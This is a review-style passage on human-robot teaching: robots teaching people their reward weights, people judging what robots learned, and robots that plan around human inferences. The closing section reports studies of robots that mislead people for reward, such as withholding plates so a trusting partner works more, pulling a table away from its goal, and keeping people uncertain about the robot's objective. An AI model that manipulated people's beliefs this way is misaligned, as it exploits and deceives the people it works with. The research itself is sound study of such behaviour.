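The robot teaches in lessons, each covering a few related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty. It demonstrates these one at a time, then gives a diagnostic test in which the person predicts its path through a new layout. The tests look different from the demonstrations and include distracting clutter, so that copying a remembered path is less likely to work.

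If the answer is right, the next lesson begins. If it is wrong, the person sees the correct path next to their own, followed by a simple remedial demonstration and another test. Anyone who also fails this test gets further tests with feedback, but no more demonstrations, until they answer correctly. Lee and colleagues based this use of tests on research on the testing effect, the finding that people learn from being tested as well as from being taught.

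The robot updates the filter after every demonstration and every answer. A wrong answer is more direct evidence of what the person thinks than a demonstration, which only suggests what they may have learned. If someone predicts that the robot will walk through a patch it would avoid, the filter shifts towards weights that make walking through the better choice. To choose the remedial example, the robot samples 25 widely spaced beliefs from the filter and works out which path the person would expect under each one.

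### The closed-loop study

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. The partial-loop group also took diagnostic tests and got feedback, and the full-loop group got remedial demonstrations and tests as well. In every group, the median number of demonstrations and tests was 11 in a delivery game and 22 in a harder game where the robot could pick up a skateboard. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per game.

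The main measure was regret, here the reward lost by following the participant's predicted path instead of the robot's best one.

| Average regret per test | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard game | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both games | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Regret in the full-loop group was 43% lower than in the open-loop group (p = .027). For scale, one needless trip through mud adds 0.64 to regret. The difference came mainly from the skateboard game, and the partial-loop group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore supports the combination of tests, feedback and remedial teaching, but it doesn't show how much the particle filter contributed. A comparison with a full loop that picked remedial examples at random would have helped show this.

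The groups did not differ significantly in how often they predicted the best path, so the benefit was in making smaller mistakes. The full loop also did not significantly raise ratings of attention, ease of use, improvement or understanding. In the skateboard game, participants found the partial loop harder to use than the open loop, possibly because it exposed their mistakes without giving them further examples. Lee adds that the researchers ran the full-loop group first, to decide how many demonstrations and tests to give the others. People who sign up at different times may differ, which could account for some of the gap between the groups.

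Participants also guessed the reward weights at the end of each game. Lee checked only whether the guesses had the right signs, meaning whether participants knew if each feature was good or bad for the robot. Between 52% and 59% of each group did, with the full-loop group only slightly ahead. People could apparently make predictions that lost less reward without learning the weights much better, which resembles the exemplar learning that Huang proposed.

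### Telling people the weights

If the aim is to convey a few numbers, the robot could state them. Lee tested this in a follow-up with 204 people, again in three groups of 68. The first group saw a bar chart of the weights with exact values, and the chart stayed on screen during the tests. The second group went through the full loop, and the third got both.

People who saw only the numbers had an average regret of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for people who had the full loop and 0.22 for people who had both. In the skateboard game, their regret was 1.07, about three times that of the other groups. Yet they rated their understanding higher than the full-loop group did (4.21 against 3.65 out of 5) and found the method easier to use. They rated their understanding before the tests, when they had not yet had to apply the numbers.

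The comparison is a little unfair to the group given the weights as numbers, which went straight to the final tests while the others had practised. The full-loop group's scores match those of the first study exactly, so Lee seems to have reused that group's data. Lee notes that Sanneman and Shah had found that stating the weights worked best in their own tasks, so the result may depend on how hard it is to plan with the weights.

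This difficulty also affects the particle filter. People who could see the correct weights still made serious mistakes, so a wrong answer can come from poor planning as well as from a wrong belief. The filter treats every wrong answer as evidence of a wrong belief about the weights, so the robot may try to correct a belief that was already right.

### Learning from wrong examples

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils an incorrect solution and ask them to find the mistake. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used this method to teach people how a robot behaves. The study used the same two games and a fixed sequence of demonstrations, tests and feedback. A control group of 14 people predicted the robot's path in each practice test. Another 13 also explained their reasoning in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong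 with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. One mistake was to cut through mud to reach a package, as if mud carried a smaller penalty than two steps. All 39 participants took a test straight after the teaching, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. The delay mattered because, in classrooms, the benefit of wrong examples tends to show up in what pupils remember later.

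The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either test, nor in how much they felt they had learned or how taxing they found it. From the first test to the second, the average number of correct answers rose in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the control group, but these changes did not differ significantly (p = .59). Narayan suggests in the abstract that the methods improve retention, but the groups had only 8 to 12 people at the second test, too few to support that claim. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

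The written explanations may be more useful than the test scores. Two coders sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they showed. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly weighed the pros and cons of features, as an IRL learner would, and only 2 mostly referred to earlier examples. The first group also tended to predict better. In Lage and colleagues' medical task, by contrast, most people matched new cases to old ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Narayan's participants could see where each action would lead. Asking people to explain a choice may also lead them to consider trade-offs they would otherwise ignore.

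### When people don't know the features

All these methods assume that the person knows every feature the robot's reward depends on and lacks only the weights. Lee and colleagues made this roughly true in their study by telling participants the features before each game. They also replaced mud and recharging stations with coloured shapes so that participants would not bring in expectations about real mud. A passenger in a self-driving car isn't told the features and already has many expectations about driving.

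Early versions of these simple games let the robot quit whenever finishing the task would lose it more reward than it gained. People found its decisions to quit especially hard to predict. Lee suspects that they were working out how to complete the task without considering whether the robot should. The researchers removed the option from later versions.

The particle filter cannot represent a feature that only the person has in mind. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the delivery robot avoids slopes, and predicts a 4-step detour around a muddy hill. The filter would infer that they put the mud penalty at 4 or more. The robot might then show them that it walks through mud on flat ground, which they already expected, and their next answer about a hill would be wrong again. A reset would not help, because the new particles would have the same features.

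Words may work better than examples. The system in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) tells a collaborator about parts of the world they have misjudged, with messages such as "The center hallway is on fire". It looks for the smallest set of hazards it has to mention to correct the person's plan. But its designers have to supply the vocabulary in advance, and the robot still has to work out what the person is missing.

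People may also find a robot's weights harder to learn when there are many features. Each of Lee's games had three, and Lee cites evidence that people struggle to reason about relationships among more than three variables at once. For robots with many features, Lee suggests grouping related ones into a few broader concepts and teaching the weights of those.

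## What human teachers believe a robot has learned

Lee's robot used tests and a particle filter to track what its pupils had learned. A person teaching a robot also has to track what it has learned, usually just by watching it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a significant gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned.

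The teacher picks each demonstration to correct the weights they think the robot has, so an error in that estimate affects the data the robot learns from. What the robot does after learning from the demonstration changes the teacher's estimate again, and the teacher uses the new estimate to choose the next demonstration.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot wants a mud penalty of 3, and the robot learns from the owner as the noisy Bayesian observer learned from the robot. The owner first shows it the 2-step detour, then decides what to do next based on what they think the robot has learned.

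| What the owner does next | Robot's belief in w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops teaching | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Shows another 2-step detour | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Walks through a patch that would take 4 extra steps to avoid | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.245 |

An owner who thinks the robot still underestimates the penalty will repeat the detour, which makes the robot slightly less likely to settle on the right value. An owner who thinks the robot has learned the penalty will stop teaching too early. If the robot then acts on its most probable value, 5, it will take 4-step detours that lose the owner one more point than crossing the mud would. Only an owner who realises the robot now overestimates the penalty will choose the useful example.

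The robot in this example treats each demonstration as ordinary behaviour, but people may also choose actions in order to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines this distinction.

### How people react to a robot's progress

People adjust their teaching to a robot's responses even when the robot isn't learning. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) had 59 people show a humanoid robot eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window or hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or just moved the object straight to its final position. Its response to a given action stayed the same no matter how many times the person repeated it.

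People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average if the robot copied the movement, and 2.64 times if it reproduced only the final position. The second average rose to 2.99 for actions in which the movement itself is the goal, such as cleaning a window. The extra demonstrations could not have changed the robot's response.

The robot's gaze affected even the first demonstrations. These lasted 9.0 seconds on average when the robot's eyes followed the object or looked ahead to its destination, and 6.7 seconds when it stared at a fixed point. But they lasted 8.9 seconds when its gaze shifted at random, so people may have been responding to signs of attention rather than understanding.

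Teachers also differ in what they compare a robot with. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training, and asked them how they would help. Some judged the robot against the task and complained, for example, that it "fails to even touch the box". Others judged it against its own earlier or expected behaviour, so a clumsy attempt could count as progress. This fits the dog-training experiment, in which people praised or criticised the same route depending on the dog's history.

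Some participants said they would deliberately do nothing, either to let the robot become independent or to check whether it had finished learning. A robot that treated their silence as approval, or ignored it, would miss the reason they were silent. But participants only described what they would do, so the study doesn't show how often teachers actually behave this way.

### When the teacher can see the robot learning

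A teacher's estimate of what the robot has learned also depends on when the robot updates its weights and whether the teacher can see the update. Dallas and colleagues rank teaching systems by coupling, or how closely the robot's learning follows the teaching. With no coupling, the robot never learns from the interaction. With singular coupling, it learns once, after the teacher has finished. With iterative coupling, it learns between episodes, and with step coupling, it learns continuously. Hybrid systems combine several of these.

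Each system gets two positions on the scale, one for how it actually learns and one for how it appears to learn. The humanoid that Vollmer and colleagues used had no coupling, but its gaze made it appear to learn continuously.

Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers from the 195 references in an existing survey. When a robot learned only at the end, teachers tended to give redundant or overly safe demonstrations because they couldn't see what it still had to learn. Systems that also asked questions or requested particular demonstrations generally got more useful data. Teachers who saw several stages of learning had a better idea of how the robot learned, but often had to do more work, such as answering questions. No system in the sample truly learned at every step.

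These patterns are suggestive, but the review was not meant to be systematic, and some of its conclusions rest on one or two experiments. The comparisons also vary more than the timing of learning. In an experiment by Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) that the review cites repeatedly, the robots that learned during teaching also asked for demonstrations. Those requests may have led teachers to give better examples even if they had no better idea of what the robot knew.

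### A teacher who tracks the robot's weights

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, give a mathematical model of the teacher's side of the loop. Their robot learns reward weights from demonstrations by Bayesian IRL. Whenever the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot predicts where it will go by averaging over its current beliefs:

P(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, θ) b(θ).

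Here s is the situation, a is a possible action, and b(θ) is the probability the robot assigns to the weights θ. The robot then indicates the most probable action, moving faster when it is more confident.

This signal could help the delivery robot's owner. After seeing one 2-step detour, the robot predicts a 54% chance that the owner will walk through a patch with a 4-step detour. After seeing a second 2-step detour, it predicts a 54% chance that the owner will go around that patch. An owner who was about to walk through would see that the robot now overestimates the mud penalty.

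Huang and colleagues simulate two kinds of teacher who use such signals. The "iterative" teacher keeps one estimate of the robot's beliefs, which at first gives every set of weights the same probability. If the robot makes an unexpected prediction, the teacher shifts this estimate towards weights that would have produced it. The teacher then uses Bayes' rule to work out what the robot will learn from the demonstration. The "uncertainty-aware" teacher considers several possible robots, with different starting beliefs or different features, and favours those that fit the predictions. Both teachers choose the next demonstration that should most improve the robot's accuracy.

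A teacher who knew the robot's starting beliefs and learning rule could calculate what it had learned without feedback, so the simulations gave the teacher a wrong model of the robot. Feedback improved teaching only when the robot started with a biased belief that it could still correct. If the robot lacked a feature, or learned separate weights for each bin, it could not learn the task from any examples. Feedback usually helped teachers recognise this, whereas teachers without it overestimated the robot's performance. The uncertainty-aware teacher estimated performance almost perfectly, but its list of possible robots always included the real one.

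The researchers then asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner two sorting rules. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When feedback was on, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted before the object went to the right one. To measure how wrong teachers were about the learner, the researchers subtracted the learner's accuracy on each rule from each teacher's rating of how well it understood that rule.

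| How the learner started | Effect of feedback on final accuracy | Effect of feedback on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all weights | No difference | Better estimates of what the learner knew about both rules |
| Strong bias towards the nearest bin | Higher | More examples from the outer ring |
| No shape feature | Lower | Better estimates for the outer-ring rule, more examples from that ring, longer teaching |

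In the last case, people kept teaching the outer-ring rule until they realised that the learner could not learn it. A learner without the shape feature can only fit these examples using other features, which is probably why its accuracy fell. Feedback gave teachers a more accurate picture of the robot, but it also led them to give the robot more examples that it was bound to misinterpret.

Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though not the fall in accuracy. The statistics also overstate the evidence. The test of final accuracy has 1,925 error degrees of freedom, but 87 people with two sessions each produce only 174 final scores. The analysis seems to have included each step of a session as a separate observation.

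In a second study, 17 students taught a physical robot that started with the bias towards the nearest bin and turned its head to the bin it expected. Nobody explained the gaze to them. Nine students worked out that it showed what the robot believed, and their robot learned more accurately with feedback than without (p = .01). The other eight thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had been, and feedback did not measurably improve their teaching. Yet with feedback, those eight also found it easier to tell when to stop (p = .036) and what the robot knew (p = .049). Familiarity may partly explain this, since feedback again came second, but the result suggests that teachers can gain confidence from a signal they have misunderstood.

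### What a robot's questions reveal

When a robot learns by asking questions, people also infer from those questions what it already knows, and they can be wrong. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it might ask about two paths, a low one that stacks the dishes and a high one that does not. The robot would learn about height from the answer, but the person may conclude that it is still unsure about stacking too.

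Their model summarises the robot's learning as a list z. This contains the average and standard deviation of each feature over the trajectories that the robot would choose under its current beliefs. The person expects a question Q to resemble that summary:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖z_Q − z‖²),

where z_Q is the same summary for the trajectories in the question. Suppose the robot's trajectories always have a stacking error of 0, while their height averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with two paths at heights 0.2 and 0.8, both of which stack the dishes, matches this exactly. If the higher path also misses the stack by 1 unit, the squared distance is 0.5 and the question becomes only 61% as likely. A person who sees it will therefore shift towards the view that the robot is unsure about stacking. The model assumes that people consider only the last few questions.

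The robot can use this model to choose questions that are informative and also give an accurate impression of what it knows. In a test with ten people, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to 12 questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. When it considered only how informative a question was, people never became confident in it and answered all 12. When it also considered the impression it gave, they stopped after about six.

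This is the most direct evidence here that a wrong estimate of a robot's reward weights makes people teach for too long. But the sample is tiny, and even with the better questions, most people taught for longer than necessary.

### A learner that models biased teachers

Habibian and colleagues model the person as having a short memory but otherwise reasoning by Bayes' rule. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) designed a learner that also takes into account two common biases in how teachers reason. Participants in their study taught card-sorting rules, not reward weights.

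Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. Each rule is based on one feature: cards with one value go in bin 1, cards with another go in bin 2, and cards with the third can go in either. For example, red cards might belong in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2, and green cards in either. There are 24 possible rules. The teacher sorts one card at a time, and the learner responds to each with a statement about the rule.

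The learner has a belief about the rule and a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the teacher thinks the learner believes. The framework for these nested beliefs is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't observe the state of the world directly and so assigns probabilities to the possible states. In an I-POMDP, each possibility also includes a model of another agent, which can contain a model of the first. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) had already proposed this framework for robots with human teachers. Finding the best long-term plan in an I-POMDP takes an enormous amount of computation, so Callaghan and colleagues use the framework only to update beliefs.

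The first bias is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For the colour rule, red and blue cards seem typical, so the teacher keeps sorting them and doesn't rule out the other features. Suppose the teacher first puts a card with one solid red diamond in bin 1, which leaves 16 of the 24 rules possible. A second red card in the same bin leaves 14 if it differs from the first only in number, but 10 if it also differs in fill and shape. A teacher who thinks only about redness would see no difference between these two cards.

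In an I-POMDP, an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. Callaghan and colleagues model the heuristic by making this probability depend also on similarity:

Ω_C(s, o) = P(o | s, cos(Φ(s), Φ(o)); β).

Here o is the observation, such as a card in a bin, and s combines the rule with a model of the other agent. The cosine measures how similar the features of o and s are. The number β sets how much this similarity counts, so it is not the rationality coefficient of the Boltzmann rule.

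The second bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes or expects. The model of it uses the same altered function as the representativeness heuristic, but to distort what the teacher infers from the learner's statements rather than what the teacher thinks the learner will infer from a card. For example, someone teaching the colour rule would expect statements about red and blue, not about diamonds.

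To detect these biases, the learner assigns probabilities to several models of the teacher, each with a different value of β. After each card, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the card. In simulations, the correct model's probability reached 0.99 for a biased teacher and 0.9 for an unbiased one. Real people can also choose uninformative cards because they are careless or plan badly, and the study did not measure its participants' biases independently.

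### Two kinds of statement

By default, the learner makes a confidence statement about a part of the rule that it would gain a lot from resolving. It starts the statement with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on its belief. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) explain in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* that without such an opening, a learner that says red cards belong in a pile sounds certain, even if it has not yet ruled out that diamonds define the pile. Repetitive or seemingly irrelevant statements can have the opposite effect, leading a teacher to go over something the learner has already mastered.

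The other kind is an understanding statement, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape". The learner makes one when its actual belief about a feature differs enough from the belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it. It then adds a confidence statement, for instance that the class could still be fill. From the two statements, the teacher can learn what the learner thinks they are trying to teach and what the teaching has left open.

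The learner can misjudge the teacher's intention. In one simulation with an unbiased teacher, it suggested that the teacher wanted squiggles in bin 1, but the rule put diamonds there.

### What the second-order learner changed

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people for an in-person study and analysed data from 30, excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two who had software problems. Each participant taught three virtual learners, in an order that varied between participants. The second-order learner worked as described above. A matched learner made two confidence statements whenever the second-order model would have produced its pair of statements, and a random learner made two at random times. Participants earned a bonus for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule.

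The main measure was how informative each card was, as a fraction of the most informative card available at that point.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of cards after one statement | Second-order and matched learners better than random (F(2,58) = 7.16, p < .002) |
| Informativeness of cards after two statements | Second-order learner better than both others (F(2,58) = 7.89, p < .001) |
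| Premature attempts to stop | Marginally fewer with the second-order learner (p < .10) |
| Cards placed before successfully stopping | Marginally fewer with the second-order learner (p < .09) |
| Cards placed after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Time per card and length of session | No significant difference |
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 for the second-order learner, 3.14 for each of the others |
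| Confidence, relevance of feedback and pleasantness | No significant difference |

The researchers take the first result as evidence that the second-order model picks good moments for the longer feedback, but there is a simpler explanation. The second-order and matched learners made a single statement when the model detected no sign of a mistaken belief, and people were probably teaching well at those moments anyway. The random learner also made single statements when people were teaching badly, so the cards could differ even if the timing had no effect on anyone.

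The second result is more convincing, because the second-order and matched learners used the same model to decide when to make two statements. The difference between them (p < .0025) suggests that the understanding statements helped people choose better cards. It doesn't show that the learner had identified the right bias, since an explicit reminder of which possibilities remained open might help any teacher.

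The study offers little evidence on knowing when to stop teaching, because the number of cards placed after the learner knew the rule, a direct measure of redundant teaching, did not differ. Card rules are also much simpler than reward weights. A learner can rule out a wrong card rule completely, but a set of weights can be nearly right, and several features can matter at once.

### Teaching better without understanding the robot better

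The participants who taught the second-order learner chose better cards but were no more confident that they understood what it knew. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, found something similar with 150 people who taught a virtual robot a puzzle. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed it three tokens and wrote down what they were trying to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, so someone who wanted to teach it about large tokens but showed three small ones would teach it about small ones instead.

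One group got feedback on whether the robot had learned what they intended, based on a language model's judgment of their written explanations. A second group learned only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third got neither kind of feedback. The first group taught the robot 81% of what it needed, the second 73% and the third 68%. The first group clearly did better than the third (p = .003), but its advantage over the second only just reaches significance in a one-sided test (t(98) = 1.66), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10.

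Richter and colleagues conclude that feedback about intentions also improved people's understanding of how the robot learns, but the participants' answers don't support this. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning, the first group averaged 2.06 out of 5, while the other groups averaged 2.24 and 2.28.

People's ratings of their own understanding may be poor evidence either way, as the students who misread the robot's gaze suggest. Teachers could instead predict what the robot will do in unfamiliar situations, as Lee's participants did, which would test their understanding more directly.

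## Robots that plan around what people will infer

People who infer a robot's weights from its behaviour usually assume the robot is just doing its task. A robot that can predict their inferences may have reason to act differently, because each action changes what people believe as well as the state of the task.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner will lay boards over the mud once they think the mud penalty, w, is above 4. The robot's true penalty is 3, and it reaches a patch that takes 4 extra steps to avoid. It would lose 3 points by walking through and 4 by going around. But if the owner updates like the noisy Bayesian observer, one detour raises their average estimate of w from 3 to 4.31. The robot loses 1 extra point on the detour, then avoids losing 3 at every patch it would otherwise have crossed. The owner applied Bayes' rule correctly, but used a likelihood for a robot that ignores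 what they will conclude.

Lee's demonstrations and Tian and colleagues' teaching robot also relied on predictions of what people would learn, but they were designed to make people's beliefs accurate. The delivery robot is not rewarded for making people's beliefs accurate.

### Four models of the person

Losey and Sadigh model the interaction as a game between a robot that knows both parties' reward functions and a person who knows only their own. The robot's best plan depends on which of four kinds of person it assumes it is interacting with.

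| The robot's model of the person | What the person is supposed to believe |
|---|---|
| Already informed | The robot's true objective |
| Teachable to any objective | Whatever objective suits the robot best |
| Fully rational | An estimate based on the robot's actions, allowing for the robot's attempts to influence it |
| Trusting | An estimate based on the robot's actions, assuming that the robot acts as if the person already knew its objective |

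A fully rational person is hard to plan for, because their response depends on the robot's plan and the robot's plan depends on their response. One has to solve for both at once. The trusting model avoids this. For each possible θ, the robot works out what a robot with no interest in influencing anyone would do. The trusting person weights these predictions by their current belief and picks the best reply, so the robot can calculate the person's next action from

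s = (x, θ_h, b),

where x is the physical state, θ_h is the person's own weights and b is the person's belief about the robot's weights. After each robot action, x changes according to physics and b changes according to the person's update rule, which can be Bayesian or gradient-based.

Only the robot still has decisions to make, so the game has become a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The planning algorithm treats the person's belief like any other part of the state that the robot's actions can change. The plan therefore includes misleading actions whenever they increase the robot's total reward, even if nobody rewards the robot specifically for misleading people.

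### Carrying plates

In Losey and Sadigh's main example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. In each round, one of them can bring up to two plates while the other brings none. At the end, each earns 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also loses points for carrying, equal to their own penalty factor times the square of the number of plates they carried that round. The robot's penalty factor is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The person doesn't know the robot's factor and considers all values from 0 to 1.5 equally likely.

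One plate is worth carrying if θ is below 1. A second plate in the same round adds 1 point but raises the penalty from θ to 4θ, so it is worth carrying only if θ is below 1/3. If the person knew that the robot's θ was 0.2, the robot would carry two plates in both rounds. It would earn 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person would earn 4 without carrying anything.

With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate in the first round. The person reasons that only a robot with a cost between 1/3 and 1 would do this, so they estimate the cost at the midpoint, 2/3. They then bring two plates. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points, the person has lost 2, and the table is one plate short.

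A rational person realises that the robot may be holding back. A robot with cost θ earns 4 − 8θ by carrying everything and 3 − θ by bringing one plate and leaving the rest to the person. Holding back therefore earns more when θ is above 1/7, so a rational person who sees one plate infers a cost between 1/7 and 1 and estimates it at the midpoint, 4/7. This is above 1/3, so the rational person also brings two plates, and the rewards are the same as before. The estimate of 4/7 is too high for this robot, whose cost is near the bottom of the range, but it is correct on average across all robots that would bring one plate. The trusting person's estimate of 2/3 is too high even on average.

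The difference matters more if the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's cost is low.

| Person and prior | Estimate of the robot's cost | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Rational, uniform prior | 4/7 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, uniform prior | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
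| Rational, confident prior | 0.22 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, confident prior | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With the confident prior, seeing one plate isn't enough to convince the rational person that the robot's cost is above 1/3, so the robot has to carry everything. The trusting person thinks that a robot with a cost below 1/3 would have brought two plates. After seeing only one, they rule out every cost below 1/3, however likely it seemed before, so their estimate is at least 1/3.

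However, bringing two plates earns the person 2 − 1 = 1 point, exactly what they would get if the robot brought one more plate. The example therefore depends on how the person and the robot settle who carries, and Losey and Sadigh assume that both always expect the same arrangement.

### Pulling the table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, with linear physics, quadratic rewards and a person who is a gradient learner. A robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person therefore concluded that the robot cared a great deal about saving effort, and took over. At every learning rate tested, this robot earned more reward than robots that assumed an informed or a fully teachable person.

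The person's costs also fell, probably in part because their initial estimate was far too low. The robot's true effort penalty averaged 5, while the person initially estimated it at between 0.05 and 0.15, so raising the estimate at first made it more accurate. In the plate example, by contrast, the robot raises the trusting person's estimate when the true cost is low.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other version unbalanced the pendulum at the start of the task to get the person more involved. Participants did five trials with each version.

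Participants were active for more of the time with the unbalancing robot (t(9) = 4.8, p < .001), but the pendulum was upright for less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < .05). Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale (p < .001). Their ratings of how well they understood the robot's objective hardly changed (5.45 against 5.05, p = .38).

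The survey supports the claim that the robot changed people's beliefs about its objective. The participants' extra effort is weaker evidence, because a falling pendulum takes more work to balance whatever they believe about the robot. The unbalancing robot also followed a simple hand-written rule inspired by the trusting model, rather than a plan computed from it. Participants who suspected that the robot's objective differed from theirs were partly right, since its designers wanted it to increase participants' involvement as well as keep the pendulum upright.

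### When both want the same thing

A robot that shares a person's goal has no reason to exploit them, but showing the person what the robot is like can still take time. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues study this trade-off in a repeated game in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. A person and a robot arm clear a table together, and both are rewarded for the number of objects in the bins. The hidden information is what the robot can do, not its reward weights. The person doesn't know that the arm may knock over a bin it can't see, or that it can't lift a full water bottle.

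| What the robot does | Score if the person only clears cups | Score if the person also moves the bin | Score if the person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears cups. After seeing the robot fail at an action, they learn the best response to that action with probability 0.9. With three rounds, the robot should try for both bottles from the start. Its expected reward is 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, totaling 7.56, compared with 6 for doing nothing. With only two rounds, doing nothing is better, earning 4 rather than an expected 3.6. Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it should stop exploring once they have and repeat the best action they already understand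 until the game ends.

A three-round experiment with 60 people compared this robot with one that assumed a single failure would teach people the best response to all its actions. The second robot started with the nearest bottle, a less serious failure, and then tried for both bottles. But in one version of the experiment, six of its ten partners had not worked out from the first failure that they should empty the other bottle. The robot with the more accurate model scored 42% higher when it couldn't observe whether people had learned, and 52% higher when it could (p < .001 for the overall effect). Its model was still optimistic, since 73% of people learned after the first failure and the model predicted 90%.

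In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) look for cases in which a cooperative robot should reveal nothing. In their example, a person and a robot jointly move along a line for five steps. Both earn 1 point if they end at the near block and 2 if they end at the far block. A "capable" robot can move either way, but a "confused" one can move only towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. From one starting point close to the near block, the best policy for both kinds of robot is to move to that block, so the person never finds out which kind it is.

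This result seems to require a person who learns slowly. Someone who recognised a capable robot from its first move could start towards the far block and still have time to turn back, for an expected score of 1.2 instead of 1. In the simulations, too, withholding information was optimal more often when people learned slowly or the interaction was short. In very short interactions, it was sometimes optimal even with an ideal Bayesian learner.

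In an online study with 30 people, teams scored higher in short driving tasks when the robot withheld its type than when it revealed it (t(179) = 2.62, p < .05). Another 13 people built block towers with a robot arm. They identified its type correctly 75% of the time when it revealed its type and 48% of the time when it withheld it, which is no better than guessing. They again scored higher with the robot that withheld its type (p < .001), but showed no clear preference for either robot. Most of the points came from choosing the same block as the robot, and the robot that withheld its type chose the same blocks whichever type it was. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey acknowledge that this may have made that robot's actions easier to predict.

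*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* considers an AI assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that such an assistant must sometimes take an action that gives the person less information, even when an otherwise equivalent action would give more. One reason is that the choice itself may tell the person something more important that only the assistant knows. The assistant may also hide information to learn about the person's preferences from what they choose without it, although this reason disappears if the person can simply state those preferences.

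A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one route beats another by 1 point on half of all days and by 7 points on the rest. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who doesn't know which kind of day it is acts on the average difference of 4 points, and loses an average of 0.07 points a day by sometimes choosing the worse route. If the assistant tells them the day's difference, they choose the worse route on 27% of the 1-point days, and their average loss across all days rises to 0.14 points. If people really choose this way, the assistant does better by saying nothing.

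Emmons and colleagues call such actions interference, not deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. In the plate example, the rational person knows the robot's policy, whereas the trusting person is wrong about it and therefore makes a biased estimate.

### Keeping people uncertain

A robot whose objective differs from a person's may lose its influence over that person once they learn its objective. Sagheb and colleagues found that robots lost influence over time if they modeled people as always responding in the same way.

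Their drone, which tried to cross a room before people did, therefore earned a bonus for keeping people unsure of its reward function:

R + λ H(φ),

where R is the task reward, φ is the person's belief about the robot's reward, H is the entropy of that belief (a measure of uncertainty), and λ sets the size of the bonus. In practice, the drone switched randomly between yielding early and yielding late. It spent significantly less time backing away from people than a drone that always yielded at the same distance (p < .001).

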